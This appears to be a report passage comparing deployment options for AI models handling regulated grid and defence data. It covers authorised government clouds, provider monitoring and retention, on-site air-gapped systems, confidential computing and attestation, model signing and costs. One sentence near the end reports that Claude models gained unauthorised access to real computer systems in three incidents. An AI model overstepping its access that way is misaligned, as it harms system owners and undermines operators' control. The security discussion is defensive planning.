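Outdated models used to be a good reason to avoid government clouds. In April 2026, Microsoft listed GPT-5.1, released the previous November, as the newest OpenAI model in Azure Government. The delay has since shrunk, though unevenly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July (*Introducing GPT-5.6 series*), and it reached Azure Government two months later (Microsoft, *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*, 2026). GPT-6.2 arrived in public Azure on 17 November (Microsoft (2026) called it "enterprise-ready from day one"), but Microsoft had apparently not brought it to Azure Government by early December.

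AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has been faster with Anthropic's models. Its Bedrock service offers models from several developers in GovCloud, two US regions for government and regulated customers. AWS's GovCloud notice, *Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's new frontier model is now available* (2026), is dated 1 September, the same day as the public-cloud notice.

However, a model can be available in an authorised cloud before it is authorised itself, because AWS puts each model through approval separately. In June AWS (2026) announced that GPT-5.4, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss and several of NVIDIA's open-weight Nemotron models had been approved at FedRAMP High and at IL4 and IL5, the Pentagon's levels for sensitive but unclassified data. It described Claude Opus 4.8 only as available. A month earlier, the newest Anthropic model in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock models* was Claude 4.5, from autumn 2025.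 A contractor that needs an authorised model may therefore have to wait months after a launch notice, and should check AWS's current list, where FedRAMP High is now called "Class D".

Microsoft obtained FedRAMP High and IL4/IL5 approval for its OpenAI service as a whole, and Microsoft (2024) counted GPT-4o as part of that service. Microsoft did not state an approval level when it announced GPT-5.6, so a customer should ask which approvals, if any, cover that model.

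Google's equivalent, Assured Workloads, adds location and staffing controls to its ordinary cloud instead of using separate regions. Anthropic's *Claude for government* lists Claude on Assured Workloads at FedRAMP High but not IL5. Google's own Gemini models reached IL5 in December 2025, when the Pentagon put them on GenAI.mil, a chat service for its staff.

The distinction between public APIs and authorised clouds is also becoming less clear. Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* (2026) reports that OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 through its own FedRAMP-certified API. The certification is at Moderate, the level that defence contracts require for CUI. The relay maker could perhaps send the shipyard's procedures to this API if OpenAI accepts the contract's duties on cyber incidents. The warship drawings would still need a service that only US persons can access.

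### Who may use them, and for what

AWS opens GovCloud to government agencies and to US companies in regulated industries, if a US person holds the account. Since June, support staff for all GovCloud customers have been US citizens by default. Anthropic tells customers with ITAR data to use Claude in GovCloud.

AWS still allows descriptions of a customer's custom models to leave the region, but only when the customer asks it to investigate a fault. It also prohibits export-controlled data in the settings for a model evaluation, including storage names and tags. The relay maker would therefore have to keep a warship's breaker settings out of those names and tags, as well as away from foreign engineers.

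Product names can also be misleading. Claude in Bedrock has government approval, but "Claude Platform on AWS", which is Anthropic's own API with AWS billing, does not. Claude for Government is approved at FedRAMP High, and FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that the product had Fable 5.1 by 9 September. Contractors can buy it, but it is a desktop application for their own staff, so the relay maker could not build its assistant on it.

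The relay maker could not use Claude for the shipyard in any case. The Department of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026, after a dispute over Anthropic's restrictions on military use of its models. A federal court in California ruled one designation unlawful in August, but the appeals court in Washington upheld another in September. Anthropic says the designation covers the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts and subcontracts. Although Claude has IL5 approval in GovCloud, a naval supplier therefore needs another model for such work, such as GPT-5.4 or gpt-oss.

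### What monitoring remains in an authorised cloud

How much monitoring remains depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.8, Bedrock stores neither prompts nor answers, so nobody at AWS or Anthropic can look for patterns across several weeks of use. With Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, AWS keeps both for up to 30 days and its staff may read them, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Anthropic does not receive them. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that in June customers had to agree to send them to Anthropic. A vendor that wrote its compliance file in June would have had to rewrite it by November.

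Anthropic applies the retention rule on Google's and Microsoft's clouds too, so moving to another cloud does not avoid it. However, a customer can set its AWS account to zero retention, and Bedrock then refuses any request to a model that requires storage. This is a stronger safeguard than a promise in a contract, but the assistant could stop working if someone carelessly switches it to a model that requires storage.

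Human review brings back the access problems with BCSI and ITAR data. AWS's *Data retention* does not say who reviews GovCloud traffic, so a vendor should get the answer in writing before using Fable there.

The less famous models may suit a utility better for this purpose. AWS says that the newer engine that runs GPT-5.4, gpt-oss and Nemotron in GovCloud has "zero operator access", meaning that AWS's own administrators cannot access the data it is processing. A utility could offer this assurance, with supporting documents, as evidence that no individual at the provider can read its BCSI, though it would have to do more of the monitoring itself.

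Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is meant to avoid this choice by having the customer store the monitoring data and review the alerts. It entered public beta in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Anthropic does not charge for it, but the customer's cloud company bills for storage and data transfer. Anthropic is also working to support products that other companies sell to eligible customers, which the relay maker would need.

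OpenAI is developing a version of its own system that stores content encrypted with keys only the customer controls. An alert could lead OpenAI to act against an account even though its staff can't read the conversation. A technician's innocent questions about disabling a relay might trigger an alert, and the relay maker would then have to decide whether to give OpenAI the text to appeal.

### Closed models on the customer's site

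Until recently, few customers without the standing of Los Alamos could get a leading closed model on their own premises. Google began offering Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud, its hardware and software for customers' sites, in 2025. Anthropic's models became available on customers' premises on 2 December 2026. Amazon's *AWS and Anthropic extend partnership to help even more organizations* (2026) describes how regulated customers can run Claude in their own data centres through AWS AI Factories. Each AI Factory is an installation of AWS equipment that AWS operates for a single customer, and the customer supplies the building and power.

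An AI Factory keeps data in the building, but the customer still has to ask who at AWS can log in, and from where. Google also sells an air-gapped version, which has no connection to Google or the internet. An update to such a system has to cross the gap by hand or through a one-way device, typically like this:

1. The provider packages the new weights, server software and filters, and signs the package with a private key.
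2. The customer's staff download it on a connected machine, check the signature and scan the files.
3. They carry it in on approved media, or send it through hardware that lets data pass inwards only.
4. Staff inside check the signature again, install the package on a test system and run their own questions through it.
5. They switch over at an agreed time and keep the old version in case the new one fails.

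Logs stay on the customer's site unless the customer exports them. If the server crashes, staff can remove prompts and diagrams from the crash report before sending it to the provider, or let an engineer with suitable clearance visit. Automated classifiers can still run on the site, but the provider does not see their alerts.

The provider ships a finished system, with filters and weights that it has tested together. The relay maker would not have to compress a model or retrain an add-on each time, which would remove one of the slowest stages in delivering a fix. The utility would still have to do its own evaluation and wait for an outage.

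An on-site closed model offers better continuity than a cloud model because it keeps running when the network or the provider's service fails. How long the customer may run it depends on the contract. The customer has no general right to use a closed model after its licence ends, and a licence that needs periodic renewal could stop the software on a fixed date. A government order against the developer might also prevent support and updates.

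### Confidential computing

Confidential computing, which runs the model in sealed memory, is meant to let a customer use a cloud without trusting its administrators.

First, the cloud starts a virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that stays inside the chip. An administrator who copies the memory gets only encrypted data. The graphics processor needs its own protected mode because it does most of the model's arithmetic, and the two chips encrypt the data they send each other.

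The next step is attestation, in which the hardware proves what software it is running. The chip hashes the software as it loads, then signs a report containing the hashes with a key that traces back to the manufacturer. The report also includes a fresh random number from the relay maker, so nobody can replay an old report from an uncompromised machine.

The key service on the relay maker's premises checks the signature and compares the hashes with a list of approved versions. If they match, it releases the key for the substation diagrams in a form that only that sealed machine can open. The machine decrypts the diagrams, runs the model and encrypts the answer for the technician. If an administrator had altered the inference server to record prompts, the server's hash would have changed and the key service would not have released the key.

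Attestation identifies the software a server is running but does not prove that it is safe. An approved server could still have a flaw that leaks prompts, and a hash is of little use unless someone the customer trusts has examined the code it identifies. Attestation is also vulnerable to physical attacks. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing under $1,000, attached to a server's memory, to extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected systems. An attacker can use such keys to forge an attestation report. The need for physical access makes the attack unlikely in a guarded data centre, but the staff there may have that access, and the customer was trying to avoid having to trust them.

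Sealed memory fits the grid rules fairly well, because a cloud administrator would hold BCSI but could not use it. Auditors may still want to see the attestation records.

No authority appears to have ruled on whether it satisfies the ITAR encryption exemption. A vendor could argue that the provider never receives a usable key and so lacks the means of decryption. But the data is still decrypted on a machine the provider owns, outside the sender's and recipient's own networks, and the State Department refused to allow even a brief decryption for spell-checking. The argument against the exemption seems somewhat stronger, particularly if the server is abroad. A vendor that wants to rely on the exemption should first ask the State Department for an advisory opinion.

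Inside the United States, the vendor may not need the exemption if it uses a US provider and keeps foreign persons out. Attestation records would help show that a foreign administrator could not have read the data, but the provider should still keep foreign administrators away from the keys.

### What a self-hosting vendor can promise by contract

A vendor that keeps its own open-weight model can replace some of what a provider does by writing duties into its contracts. The relay maker could sign each model file it ships, so that a utility's server rejects any file altered since. This is already practical, since the Open Source Security Foundation published a tool and format for signing models in April 2025 and NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue. A signature shows who released a file, so it would stop a dishonest administrator from substituting a copy with its refusals removed,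 but it would not reveal a fault already in the file when the relay maker signed it.

A second clause could require the relay maker to tell every customer about a flaw within, say, two working days of learning about it. Utilities' supply-chain plans already cover the disclosure of known vulnerabilities, but a lawyer might read that as only software bugs. The contract should therefore also name dangerous wrong answers and successful hijackings, and include a test that customers can run on their own copy of the model.

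Sharing incident data is harder, because each utility worries about exposing its own mistakes. The electricity industry exchanges threat reports through the E-ISAC, which NERC operates, and MITRE began a scheme for sharing AI incidents in 2024. Both are better suited to attacks than to a bad relay setting that a technician entered in good faith. The relay maker could collect those cases and send all five utilities an account with the names removed.

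Finally, an outside firm could test the finished assistant, including its add-on, filters and document store. CAISI's published tests cover only the original models, so they are just a starting point. Large developers sometimes bring in outside reviewers. After Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents, it planned an independent review with the evaluator METR.

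There is little public evidence that infrastructure vendors make all these promises about language models. Signing has the best record, and vendors commonly notify customers of ordinary software flaws. The closest example of customers winning detailed terms comes from banking. Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest US banks, worked with Anthropic on who would hold the monitoring data and the keys, and when a person could look at the data. A small supplier has much less bargaining power, but five utilities that wrote one joint clause could probably get the relay maker to accept it.

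### The four arrangements compared

The table assumes that the on-site systems are isolated and that the vendor has not added the contract terms above.

| Arrangement | Data control | Continuity | Monitoring | Safeguards | Speed of fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hosted API | Provider processes every prompt, and the contract limits storage | Provider or government can withdraw the model | Provider's classifiers, and a searchable history unless the contract excludes it | Trained refusals and provider's filters | Often hours or days, sometimes without notice |
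| Hosted model in an authorised cloud | Cloud company processes prompts in an approved region | As above, and some models arrive late | Depends on the model, from no stored history to 30 days with human review | As above | Similar for the service, slower for newly authorised models |
| Closed model on site | Prompts stay in the building | Runs offline for as long as the licence allows | Customer only | Trained refusals and whatever filters the provider ships | Weeks or months, depending on the customer |
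| Self-hosted open-weight model | Prompts stay on machines the vendor or operator controls | Indefinite for the current copy, uncertain for its successor | Vendor or operator only | Trained refusals, which fine-tuning may weaken, and filters the vendor adds | Weeks or months, and the vendor has to adapt and test each fix |

The authorised cloud's main weakness is continuity. Microsoft publishes retirement dates for Azure Government, which helps a vendor plan, but the models retire quickly compared with substation equipment. The April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 is due to retire in October 2027, after 30 months. Microsoft removed one version of GPT-4o from Azure Government six months before some public-cloud customers lost it. An authorised cloud also would not have protected a product built on Fable 5 during the June suspension, because Anthropic disabled the model for everyone.

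Hosting an open-weight model in an authorised cloud removes much of that risk. The relay maker could run gpt-oss in GovCloud, with AWS patching the servers, and keep the same weights on a small machine of its own. If AWS retired the model or a cable failed, the relay maker could switch the assistant to the local copy with few changes to its answers. Both copies would need testing. The model would be weaker than Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2, but it should be good enough to search manuals.

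### Cost and staffing

Good public figures for small suppliers are scarce, but a rough calculation suggests that staff will cost more than computing. Suppose five utilities each have 40 technicians who ask ten questions a day, 250 days a year, for a total of 500,000 prompts. If each prompt contains 10,000 tokens of manual pages and each answer has 500 tokens, the technicians will use 5 billion input tokens and 250 million output tokens a year. At an assumed $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a hosted model would cost $18,750 a year.

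One small server for each utility and a spare, at an assumed $15,000 each, would cost $90,000, or $18,000 a year over five years. On these assumptions, the computing costs of the two options are almost the same. But an engineer who spends half the week patching servers, testing new weights and visiting isolated sites could add $100,000 a year. The hosted version also needs staff to collect compliance evidence and rerun tests when the provider changes something, but they don't have to maintain the servers.

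Prices for an on-site closed model are negotiated, and a customer that has to supply data-centre space for one is likely to be a large utility or an agency. The relay maker might do better to connect its assistant to a customer's existing system.

A supplier with a single AI engineer also needs someone to install urgent patches when that engineer is ill or on holiday. It could hire a contractor, but a contractor working on the shipyard's machine would have to be a US person.
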